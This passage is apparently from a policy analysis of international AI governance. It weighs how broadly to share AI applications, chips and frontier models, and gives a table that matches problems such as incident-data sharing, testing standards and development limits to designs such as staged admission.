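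Access to benefits includes both access to AI applications and access to chips and frontier models. Sharing medical or educational applications widely costs little and could help many countries. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which the G20 issued in Chapel Hill, opens with what AI could do for industry and small firms. But a group can't promise everyone access to chips or frontier models if it also wants to use that access as a reward for accepting its rules.

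| Problem | Design that suits it best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident data | Broad principles, with a smaller group for sensitive details | Incidents can happen anywhere, but some details would help attackers |
| Testing standards | Staged admission | A few capable institutes can settle a method, and others can adopt it without reducing its value |
| Limits on development | A small group that includes the rival | Neither leading power is likely to slow down unless the other does, and each will want to verify it |
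| Access to benefits | Broad principles for everyday uses, staged admission for chips and frontier models | Everyday uses carry less risk, while scarce or powerful technology can reward countries that accept the rules |
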